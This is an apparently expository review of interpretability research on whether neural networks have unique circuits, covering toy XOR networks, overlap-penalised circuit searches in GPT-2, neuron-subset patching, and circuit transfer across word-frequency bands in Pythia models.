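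One possible algorithm for the four-neuron network is "at least one input is 1, and not both are", with h₃ representing the first half. If the network runs on (0,1) but h₃ is set to the value it has for (0,0), the algorithm predicts 0, because "at least one input is 1" is now false. The network still outputs 1 because h₂ is active. The algorithm predicts the output correctly for 14 of the 16 possible pairs of inputs, so the IIA is 87.5%. When the same test is run on the isolated circuit {h₃,h₄}, all 16 predictions are correct. An explanation can therefore fit an isolated circuit perfectly and still fail in the intact network, because another route to the output remains active there.

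The results of the second strategy are therefore more impressive than the count of 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that aligned causally with the same network, and a single algorithm that aligned with different parts of it. Superfluous edges cannot explain why different algorithms pass the alignment test, because each algorithm gives different predictions about what an intervention will do. But the test covers a limited set of interventions, so two algorithms can both pass if their predictions differ only for interventions outside that set.

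### What makes the number rise or fall

Small networks might be unusual, so Méloux and colleagues varied the network size and training. As the layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found with the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Changing the length of training or adding noise still left multiple explanations. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but there was still more than one explanation.

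The count rises about 24,000-fold with width, but relabelled neurons and harmless edges could account for the whole increase. In a network with two hidden layers, the same change in width adds six neurons and 30 edges. Relabelling six more neurons can multiply the count by 64, and nine harmless edges can multiply it by another 512, for a combined factor of about 33,000. Wider networks may well contain more independent routes to the answer, but this increase does not establish that.

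*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines when equivalent circuits arise. Like the work Méloux and colleagues presented at ICLR a year earlier, it uses small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks. It confirms that larger hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits.

The paper found only a weak correlation between circuit uniqueness and either L1 regularization or orthogonalization. This result is less expected, since a network trained to use few connections might seem likely to have only one circuit. L1 regularization encourages a network to use few connections by adding a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero. Orthogonalization pushes the weights of different neurons towards being perpendicular, so that the neurons duplicate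 each other less.

The counting method might be partly responsible. A circuit works equally well with or without an edge whose weight is zero. If a count treats these as two circuits, ten such edges turn one working circuit into 1,024. Training for sparsity could then remove real alternatives while adding trivial ones. Whether this happened depends on how the study counted circuits, but any count that includes supersets could be inflated this way.

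The workshop paper also finds that task complexity strongly predicts non-uniqueness. Simpler tasks "collapse networks to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits". This seems to conflict with the earlier result on learning several gates. Learning several gates is a harder problem overall, so if harder problems bring more equivalent circuits, the number of circuits should have risen.

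One way to reconcile the findings is to separate the difficulty of a task from the load on the network. When a network learns AND, OR and XOR together, each gate is as simple as before, but fewer neurons are spare. A single complicated function needs more intermediate steps, and there may be more ways to arrange them.

The phrase "one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits" suggests another possibility. A network trained on an easy task might have one minimal sufficient set and many supersets that also work, while a network trained on a harder task might have several minimal sets but fewer spare edges, and so fewer supersets. The total number of perfect circuits could then fall even as the number of distinct mechanisms rose. This would fit both results, and researchers could test it by counting the minimal sufficient sets in networks trained on one gate and on several.

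### From logic gates to larger networks

Complete enumeration soon becomes impossible as networks grow, because each additional edge doubles the number of subgraphs. To get closer to a realistic task, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to classify images of digits, enumerated circuits only in its last layers, and found 3,209 valid ones. The ambiguity therefore also occurs outside logic gates. But earlier layers have already processed the information that reaches the last layers, so each of these circuits explains only the final steps of the classification. The count of 3,209 also does not separate minimal circuits from non-minimal ones.

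The two trends in the toy networks have opposite implications for language models. Language models are vastly wider than a network with five neurons per layer, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also learn an enormous number of tasks at once, which should reduce it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale. The toy networks are also multilayer perceptrons, so they lack the attention heads that perform much of the computation in the IOI circuit.

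Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that interpretability may be like sciences in which several valid theories coexist. They add that a unique explanation might be unachievable without additional constraints, but that prediction and control may not require one. For networks as small as theirs, the evidence that common criteria allow several explanations is about as strong as it could be, because complete enumeration does not depend on the quality of a search. Chen, Jin and colleagues make the corresponding claim about language models, where they have to search for the alternatives.

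## The view that many circuits coexist: searches in language models

Ordinary circuit searches are poor at finding a second circuit for the same task because nothing steers them away from the edges they found the first time. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing those edges. In GPT-2 small, they found two circuits for indirect object identification that share 4.1% of their edges, and each scores the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms for one task can coexist in a network and all be active in normal operation.

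Chen and colleagues' search clearly finds very different sets of edges. It is much less clear whether these sets are separate mechanisms, partly because they have more in common than Chen and colleagues suggest.

### A surcharge on used edges

The search builds on DiscoGP, the method that runs a circuit with every other edge set to zero. DiscoGP attaches an adjustable number l to each edge and computes a score,

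s = σ((l + noise) / T),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the score changes. The edge is on if s is above 0.5 and off otherwise. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so training adjusts l using the gradient of s instead. The random noise flips edges that are close to the threshold, so the search sees the network both with and without them.

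Gradient descent then reduces a weighted sum of four terms:

- Fidelity, which is large when the circuit gives a low probability to the full network's answer.
- Sparsity, the average of σ(l) over all edges, which grows with the number of edges likely to be on.
- Completeness, which is large when the network without the circuit does anything other than guess.
- Overlap, the sum of σ(l) over the edges of an earlier circuit, divided by the total number of edges.

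Only the overlap term is new. It has the same form as the sparsity term, so the two penalties add. If λₛ is the weight on sparsity and λₒ the weight on overlap, the penalty for keeping an edge is proportional to λₛ for a fresh edge and λₛ + λₒ for a used one. The search can still keep a used edge if the circuit would do much worse without it.

The completeness term affects how much we can learn from the complement test. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an early version of the DiscoGP paper, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) designed this term to push the rest of the network towards equal probabilities for all the candidate answers. A DiscoGP circuit that passes the complement test therefore does so partly because the search optimised for that result.

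### Two circuits for indirect objects

The two IOI circuits, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges (3.6% and 4.0% of the total). Each scores 100% with everything else set to zero. The network scores 46.2% without A and 45.8% without B, which is no better than guessing between the two names.

Circuits A and B share 96 edges. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, an overlap of 1.9%, with a standard deviation of between 6 and 7 edges. Random sets would therefore almost never share as many as 96, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to what chance would produce. Still, more than 90% of each circuit's edges do not appear in the other.

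The complement scores are harder to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. B alone gets every prompt right, but the network without A gets fewer than half right, even though it keeps 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. Either B depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other 30,000 or so edges in that network interfere with what is left of B.

Components can interfere with one another. In the four-neuron XOR network from the previous section, {h₁,h₂} works, but adding h₃ makes it fail. The completeness term also favors choices of A that leave the remaining edges performing badly.

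But suppose that adding edges never broke a working circuit. Removing A could then break the behaviour only if A contained at least one edge from every working circuit, since any circuit left intact would keep working. Two working circuits that both pass the complement test would therefore always share an edge, however large the overlap penalty. So if A and B are both "complete" in the sense used by Chen and colleagues, either they share an edge or adding edges can break a working circuit in their network.

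Chen and colleagues also found three edges that score 86.7% by themselves and whose joint removal lowers the intact network's score to 31%, which is some evidence that the circuits share an essential part. If A and B both contain these edges, that alone would explain why each passes the complement test. It would also suggest that many of the other thousand or more edges in each circuit are superfluous. Running B without the 96 shared edges would directly test whether it depends on them.

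The same uncertainty affects the claim that both circuits are active in normal operation. Chen and colleagues contrast their circuits with backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. But running B in isolation also ablates every name mover outside B, so B could rely on backup heads and still score 100%. The complement scores show that removing either circuit from the otherwise intact network takes away something the network needs, but they don't show that the two circuits supply different things.

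A and B are also much more alike when we count components instead of edges. A uses 67.7% of the components and B uses 73.0%. Their overlap is 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random sets of those sizes. Chen and colleagues point out that their search penalises edges, not components, and that the circuits differ in how information flows between components. That is reasonable, but it means the two circuits are largely different wirings of the same heads and MLP blocks. Most of their shared edges are in the early layers, with very few in the middle and late ones.

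### Twenty circuits per task

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on agreement tasks from the grammar benchmark BLiMP and on the Python docstring task. In the agreement tasks, the model has to continue a sentence with the correct form of a word. For example, "Margaret is describing" should continue with "herself" and not "himself", and "This woman sees these" with "eyes" and not "eye".

For each task, they compared a pair of circuits found with the overlap penalty to a pair that differed only in the random seed. They also ran the search 20 times under each condition and counted the edges that appeared in all 20 circuits.

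| Task | Overlap of a pair, seeds only | Overlap of a pair, with penalty | Edges in all 20, seeds only | Edges in all 20, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 18.5% | 4.1% | 20 | 11 |
| Reflexive pronoun, gender | 21.0% | 6.2% | 21 | 15 |
| Reflexive pronoun, number | 21.1% | 5.3% | 26 | 10 |
| Determiner and noun | 22.8% | 5.8% | 17 | 17 |
| Determiner and irregular noun | 19.7% | 6.2% | 19 | 9 |
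| Determiner and noun, with adjective | 23.5% | 7.5% | 23 | 22 |
| Determiner and irregular noun, with adjective | 25.9% | 6.4% | 33 | 25 |
| BLiMP, combined | 26.4% | 5.1% | 50 | 37 |
| Docstring | 21.3% | 11.0% | 39 | 18 |

The penalised pairs score between 91.3% and 100%, and the other pairs score at least 97.3%. With the penalty, the search finds circuits that are less alike but somewhat less accurate on most of the tasks. The 4.1% overlap for IOI is probably at the low end of what the search produces, because the first two circuits in the penalised IOI series share 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9%.

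Unpenalised runs on the same agreement task overlap by 18.5–26.4%, at least ten times what chance would give for circuits of about this size. But Yu and colleagues found that DiscoGP circuits for *different* agreement tasks overlap by 14.9–21.1%, which is not much less. This suggests that much of what the runs share is general machinery rather than a solution to the particular task. The comparison is rough, because their circuits came from a version of the search that also pruned individual weights.

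*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) supports this interpretation with a different experiment. For circuits made of whole components rather than neurons, ablating one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. So if a network fails the task without A, A contained something the network needs, but the network may also need it for many other tasks.

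Chen and colleagues rely most on the 20-run series. They divide the number of edges found in all 20 circuits by the number found in at least one. For IOI, the result is 0.30% without the penalty and 0.15% with it. They infer from this that the runs do not converge on a common core.

The ratio of intersection to union is a poor guide, because each additional run can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. If 20 circuits all contained the same 100 essential edges, and each had 900 others chosen at random, their union would have about 14,000 edges. The ratio would be 0.7%, even though the circuits shared every essential edge.

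The counts are evidence for a small core. If each edge had a 3% chance of appearing in a circuit, three circuits would share about one edge on average, and 20 circuits would share almost none (about 10⁻²⁶). The IOI circuits share 11 edges in the penalised series and 20 edges in the unpenalised series. Some of the excess may be edges that any working circuit needs to connect the prompt to the output. The union of the unpenalised circuits is also much smaller than expected by chance, at 6,560 edges rather than about 15,000.

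The intersection also shrinks unevenly. In the penalised IOI series, it falls from 213 edges after two runs to 25 after ten and 11 after sixteen, and the last four runs remove nothing. Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that the shared edges can be seen as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components". This description fits the numbers better than their main conclusion does.

They also replicated the series on Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. Its 20 IOI circuits share 50 edges without the penalty and 39 with it, and the penalty also reduced the number of shared edges on every other task. These circuits perform worse than the GPT-2 ones, though. The IOI circuits contain about 7% of the edges and score about 80%, where guessing would score 50%. More sets of edges can meet a lower standard, so this replication is weaker evidence for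 several good circuits than the GPT-2 results are.

### What ACDC does when the heads change places

If many circuits exist, other search methods should find them too. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, normally goes through a layer's attention heads in index order. The indices are arbitrary because the heads work in parallel. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order within each layer and left the threshold unchanged.

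With resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges and scored 90.75% on IOI. The runs used 608 different edges in total, of which 174, about half the size of an average circuit, appeared in every run despite the reordering. With zero ablation, the circuits were larger and less stable. They averaged 2,195 edges, only 302 of which appeared in every run, and their accuracy was slightly lower at 87.5%.

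The result in the four-head network depends on the order in the same way. ACDC's circuits need not be minimal, though, so some of the edges that differ between runs may be superfluous. The experiment shows that one ACDC run is not enough to identify "the" circuit, but it is weaker evidence about how many mechanisms the network has.

The results for the other two methods are also difficult to interpret. Edge Pruning gave different circuits from different seeds, and how much they differed depended heavily on the training loss. EAP, which involves no randomness, gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, and the circuits overlapped less as EAP kept more edges. But EAP's circuits did much worse on the task than ACDC circuits of the same size, so their instability is weak evidence about how the network does the task.

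### The existence theorem

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that low-overlap circuits should be common. They treat a circuit's effect on the logits as a sum of contributions from its edges. There are so many possible sets of edges that different sets should often have nearly the same sum. If the logit for the network's answer exceeds the others by a comfortable margin, a small difference in the sum will not change the answer.

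Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

1. On every prompt, the logit of the network's top token exceeds that of every other token by at least γ.
2. The logits of any circuit differ from the full network's by at most δ, where δ is less than γ/2.
3. Each edge adds its own contribution to the logits, apart from a small error.
4. There are two sets of edges with very little overlap whose total contributions differ by at most δ.

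The theorem shows that two circuits with very little overlap have the same accuracy as the full network. This is because a circuit can lower the top token's logit by at most δ and raise a rival's by at most δ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2δ. Since 2δ is less than γ, the top token stays the same.

The assumptions already contain the conclusion. Assumption 4 gives two sets with little overlap, and under assumption 2, both reproduce the full network's logits closely enough. Taken literally, assumption 2 also applies to the circuit with no edges, which would then perform the task perfectly.

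The appendix offers a counting argument for assumption 4. It divides the space of possible logit contributions into cells of width δ. If there are enough sets of edges for each cell, some cell must contain two sets with little overlap, and their contributions differ by at most δ. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that either contribution is close to the full network's, since two circuits that both perform at chance could also fall in the same cell. The proof has to assume this closeness separately.

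The counting condition is also impossible to meet in realistic cases. The proof counts one edge per head and one per MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ sets of them. The bound on the number of cells at least doubles with each logit tracked on each prompt, so with a test set of 1,000 prompts it is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even if we track only one logit per prompt. Assumption 3 is also doubtful, because a linear approximation is usually good for small changes, but these circuits remove about 97% of the edges.

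The conclusion can still hold when a sufficient condition for it fails. The four-head network has disjoint sufficient sets because its margin is larger than it needs to be, which is much the reason Chen and colleagues give. But the theorem does not establish that language models are like this, so the case for coexisting circuits there depends on the searches.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

The searches do not show whether the circuits they find are minimal. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoids this problem by using groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each.

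Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz used smaller models and a different intervention to investigate how much of such a group is necessary and whether another group could have the same effect.

The questions take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question, at the last token of the prompt. The margin here is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", and the answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

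For each question, Yavuz ranked neurons by a gradient estimate of their effect, then measured the effect of each of the top 300. The group consists of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by the estimate.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset: median (range) | Questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
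| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Groups of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Within the selected groups, a few neurons were usually enough, and for 17 of the 28 questions where the whole group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough. Yavuz identified these disjoint subsets by their margins and did not check what the models would write. The four subsets whose generated answers were checked for the *Lion King* question in Qwen all produced "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons.

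These subsets suffice to change an answer while the rest of the model runs normally, so they resemble breaking sets much more than sufficient sets, which must reproduce the answer. A behaviour can have several breaking sets even if it has only one circuit. For example, if a behaviour needs both x and y, its only minimal sufficient set is {x,y}, but ablating either x or y destroys it, so {x} and {y} are disjoint breaking sets.

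Patching the neurons promoted the new answer as well as suppressing the original, raising the new answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowering the original's by 3.7. But patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by a median of 85–92%. Part of the effect is therefore ordinary disruption, which, unsurprisingly, more than one group of neurons can cause.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and calls this comparison exploratory. The two groups also contain different questions, so something other than the margin could explain the difference. For the other nine high-margin questions, disjoint alternatives could still exist outside the 12 selected neurons.

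Simple arithmetic still makes the pattern plausible. If the neurons' effects added up exactly, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group reduced the margin by more than twice its original value. The median reduction was 1.5 times the margin in Qwen, 1.9 in Llama and 1.8 in Gemma, and Qwen had the fewest questions with disjoint subsets. Because the neurons' combined effects were somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects, disjoint subsets could also exist when the whole group's reduction was slightly less than twice the margin.

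Greater confidence should increase the number of sufficient sets, even though it reduces the number of subsets that can flip the answer. When the margin is large, it can shrink more before the answer changes, so more sets of components should be able to preserve the right answer when a researcher ablates most of the network.

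## The view that different circuits express one mechanism

When two searches return circuits with few edges in common, Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one mechanism for the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue instead that many different sets of edges carry out the same computation, and that a search picks one more or less by accident. They call these sets an equivalence class, meaning a collection whose members count as the same by some criterion. Their main criterion is that a circuit found on one kind of prompt also works on other kinds. Circuits that meet it do the same job, but showing that they do it in the same way requires further evidence.

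### Copying rare and common words

The study uses a copying task. Each prompt consists of five unrelated words, a sixth word (the target), ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target. This rule doesn't depend on which words are used, so the researchers could change them without changing the task.

They grouped words into four bands by how often the words occur in the training data of the Pythia language models, with each band covering roughly a 3.5-fold range of frequency. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths, and all the words in a prompt came from one band. A fifth condition served as the control and drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

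For each condition, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, with fresh prompts every time, producing 75 circuits. They used resample ablation, taking the substitute activations from prompts whose last five words were random. The four larger models completed at least 92.9% of the prompts correctly in every band. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, completed only 30–67% correctly, so its circuits are less informative.

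The table gives the average overlap between circuits. The last column applies the formula for chance overlap to circuits of average size.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% | 18.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 58.9% | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 44.6% | 43.0% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
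| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% | 1.4% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. The difference is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but repeating the search has a much larger effect. In the largest model, more than 60% of the edges kept across two runs on the same band appear in only one run.

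Most of the edges' apparent specialisation for particular bands is noise from the search. Many edges turned up in only one of the five conditions, but only 1–2% of these appeared in all three runs on that band, compared with 57–82% of the edges found in every condition.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the noise to redundancy. They argue that when several routes carry the same information, a tiny difference between prompts can change which one ACDC keeps. To check this, they ranked all the edges with the gradient method EAP-IG and compared each edge's rank with a cut-off equal to the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. Edges found in every condition had a median rank of less than half the cut-off. Edges found in only one condition had a median rank of 1.1 to 3.3 times the cut-off, so they were marginal choices.

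ACDC had no penalty for reusing edges, and even in the largest model its circuits share more than a third of their edges. The two circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found for indirect objects share only 4.1%. Evidence that the ACDC circuits are interchangeable may not apply to circuits from a search designed to make them differ.

### Testing a circuit on other words

If a circuit were specialised for rare words, its distinctive edges should help with rare words and do little for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call transfer efficiency. Let U be the edges found in all five conditions, S_b the edges found only for band b, and A(C, b′) the accuracy of a set of edges C on prompts from band b′. Adding S_b to U raises the accuracy on band b′ by

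Δ(b, b′) = A(U ∪ S_b, b′) − A(U, b′).

Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other four conditions divided by the gain on the band itself:

TE(b) = [¼ Σ Δ(b, b′)] / Δ(b, b), where the sum runs over all b′ other than b.

A value of 1 means the added edges help every condition equally, and 0 means they help only their own condition. The results range from 81.4% to 97.0%.

| Model | Edges found in all conditions | Whole circuit, own condition | Whole circuit, other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
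|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 61.8% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4% | 96.4% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 41.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4% | 87.9% | 85.6% | 97.0% |

The published efficiencies probably do not measure the quantity the formula defines. All five can be reproduced, to within half a percentage point, from the accuracies of the *whole* circuits. For the largest model, (85.6 − 12.4) / (87.9 − 12.4) is 97.0%. So S_b seems to have contained every edge of the circuit outside U, including edges that three or four of the five conditions share. It is not surprising that those shared edges help several bands.

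The whole-circuit accuracies are still good evidence against strong specialisation, because a circuit loses only 1.6 to 2.9 points on average when applied to other conditions. They are also easier to interpret than the efficiency ratio. The smallest and largest models both lose 2.3 points, but their efficiencies are 81.4% and 97.0%, because the core alone falls much further short of the full circuit in the largest model.

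However, the results behind this average are uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands score about 83% on their own prompts, while circuits from the two more common bands score only 72% on those prompts. On prompts from the more common bands, both groups score between 90% and 93%. The rare-word circuits therefore do better or about equally well on all the prompts, whereas specialised circuits should each do better on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the rare-word circuits' advantage to their size (about 2,500 edges against 2,100). That is plausible, but comparing circuits of equal size would test it directly.

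Circuits still have a small advantage in their own condition, and it is statistically significant in all five models. The researchers suspect that resample ablation causes this advantage, because it vanishes when they set the missing edges to zero. But the circuits of the three largest models get almost nothing right under zero ablation, so there is little left to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models is 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than under resampling but not statistically significant. The evidence that the advantage is an artefact is therefore weak.

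### Edges that all or most circuits share

The edges found in all five conditions form a connected subgraph, but they do not perform the task well by themselves. They recover 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 13.7% in the largest. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between that subgraph and the full circuit.

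An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose one step of the computation needs any two of three edges x, y and z, and the five circuits keep xy, xy, xz, yz and yz. None of the three edges appears in all five circuits, so the strict core contains none of them and cannot perform the step. But x and z each appear in three circuits and y in four, so deleting only edges that fewer circuits share leaves this step intact in every circuit.

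In these results, edges that only one or two conditions share contribute almost nothing, so much of the difference between the circuits comes from superfluous edges rather than real alternatives. This fits the view that the circuits are versions of one computation. It also means that ACDC's circuits are not minimal sufficient sets.

Padding cannot explain all of the difference, though. If all five circuits contained the same sufficient set, their common core would contain it too. In the largest model, the core gets 12.4% of the prompts right, so either there is no such set or the core's other edges interfere with it. Without interference, the five circuits must contain at least two different sufficient sets. The widely shared edges also vary from band to band. In the largest model, the sets of these edges from any two bands overlap by 65.6% on average.

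### The same tests on subject–verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on a grammar task in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". The prompt puts a noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, so agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. The main comparison uses the three frequency bands whose words could be matched for length.

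Transfer efficiency was 94–99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6–103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average. Values above 100% mean that deleting the other edges slightly improved the circuit. Pythia-410M was the only model with a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own band (1.9 points).

The replication provides less evidence about word frequency than the original experiment, because circuits from different bands differed about as much as circuits from repeated runs on one band. Frequency barely affected circuit structure, so there was little apparent specialisation to explain. The lopsided transfer also failed to replicate. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. This supports the idea that the original asymmetry came from circuit size. The main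 result, that circuits with different edges work on each other's prompts, held on this second task.

### Swapping activations between prompts

The researchers also ran an experiment that does not depend on any circuit. They gave the intact model a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another band. A swap succeeded if the model then produced the second prompt's target. In the four larger models, at least 94% of swaps succeeded for every pair of bands, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

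Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the model's internal representations are interchangeable across bands. The location of the swap makes this much weaker evidence. For each model, they report the layer where the swap worked best, which was the final layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The model's prediction depends only on the residual stream at the last position after that layer, so replacing it replaces the prediction, regardless of what earlier layers computed. The swap's success rate therefore equals the model's accuracy on the second prompt. In the two largest models, the swap came two layers before the end, when the model has probably done most of its computation.

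A network that handled rare and common words by entirely different routes would pass the same test, as long as both routes ended in a normal prediction. Swaps in the middle layers would be more informative, because the rest of the network would have to continue a computation that began with words from another band. The researchers tried swaps at every layer for a few pairs of bands, and success rose sharply in the upper layers for all of them. A detailed comparison of where that rise begins for each pair would give more direct evidence about the mechanism than the peak value does.

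### A control with two known rules

Finding no specialisation means little if the method could not have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the method on ten small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt, the cue, determines which rule applies. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a fixed table memorised during training.

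Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. These results established, before any circuit search, that the rules relied on different components.

The circuit search then gave the correct result in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9% and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1%, not far above the 14.1% expected from their sizes. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

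This control is a good check on whether the method can detect specialisation, and it makes the high transfer between frequency bands more meaningful. But the two rules give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit that copies must fail when the task requires a memorised answer, however the model implements either rule. The dispute with Chen, Jin and colleagues is about different routes to the *same* answer, which the control does not include.

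### The same answer or the same method

In the four-neuron XOR network described earlier, {h₁,h₂} and {h₃,h₄} compute the answer by different methods. If we split the four possible inputs into two bands, each pair gets every input right in both bands, so transfer is perfect even though the pairs share no neurons. The transfer test can detect circuits that compute different functions, but it cannot distinguish two methods of computing the same function.

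The copying task has the same ambiguity. The 16 different words in each prompt occur in a fixed pattern, so a circuit could find the target by matching only the last word to its earlier occurrence, or by matching all five repeated words. Both methods give the right answer on every prompt in the study. Prompts that also place the last word among the ten filler words, followed by something other than the target, would distinguish the two methods. If circuits with different edges still agreed on such prompts, that would be much stronger evidence for one mechanism than agreement across word frequencies.

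The study's best evidence about how the circuits work comes from the roles of their heads. Earlier research attributes copying to previous token heads working with induction heads, which find the word to copy. The same pairing appears in the IOI circuit. Previous token heads are over-represented in the all-condition core of every model. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target, as induction heads should, belong to the core. The circuits therefore share the main parts of a known copying mechanism, even where the edges between those parts differ.

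Other comparisons are less conclusive. The researchers tracked how the probability of the right word changes from layer to layer and found a correlation of at least 0.99 between the all-condition core and the full circuit. But the correlation is this high even in Pythia-1.4B, where the core gets 12.4% of the prompts right and the full circuit 87.9%. Since it is barely affected by such a large difference in performance, it is unlikely to reveal a subtle difference in mechanism.

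The circuits' mistakes are, if anything, evidence against this view. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits are both right or both wrong in 78–93% of cases, but circuits this accurate would agree most of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement between circuits from different bands is only 0.15–0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. Circuits that performed the same computation with the same weak points would probably fail on the same prompts more often. However, the substitute activations could also cause these mistakes, since each circuit receives them through a different set of edges.

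The model's prediction does settle later for rare words than for common ones, by about seven of the 24 layers in Pythia-1.4B. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard this as a difference in timing within the same circuit, though they could not find its cause. Whether it is a different mechanism depends on how finely one distinguishes mechanisms.

The study could also have missed smaller or finer differences, as its authors acknowledge. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions in the prompt at once, so it can't show whether circuits for two bands use the same edge at different positions. A follow-up check found a small but reliable difference of this kind between the bands. A single attention head can also carry several kinds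 of information, or features, so two circuits might send different features along the same edge.

Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three reasons why circuits might vary: the search is unstable, the network has several minimal subgraphs that work, or it has several independent pathways for the task. They consider their evidence direct support for the first two. They regard the third as possible but unproven, and say that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could provide specific evidence for it. This position is more modest than their paper's title suggests. If a network had two independent copying mechanisms and used both for every word, circuits would still transfer between frequency bands, and the researchers would have found no specialisation.

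They compare the variety of circuits to degeneracy in biology, citing a 2001 paper by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally. A system is degenerate if structurally different parts can perform the same function. The classical example, according to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, is the genetic code, in which several codons stand for one amino acid. Redundancy in the engineering sense means having several copies of the same part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article about the immune system, contrasts a boat with two engines, which has redundancy, with a boat with sails and oars, which has degeneracy. Sails and oars move the boat by different mechanisms, so the term "degeneracy" applies equally well to many circuits with one mechanism and to the coexisting mechanisms that Chen, Jin and colleagues propose.

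## The view that a circuit is relative to the ablation, the metric and the threshold

Asking which of two circuits is right for a task makes sense only if both have to perform the same computation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that a set of prompts does not specify that computation, and that the correct circuit is undefined until the researcher also chooses an ablation and a metric. The values that replace the ablated activations supply part of the task's computation, and the circuit only has to supply the rest.

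Their clearest example is a two-layer transformer that Tracr compiled from a short program. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses this edge only for the position of each character. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resample ablation replaces this information with identical information, and the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit needs the edge. The correct circuit therefore depends on the type of ablation, even when the network and the prompts stay the same.

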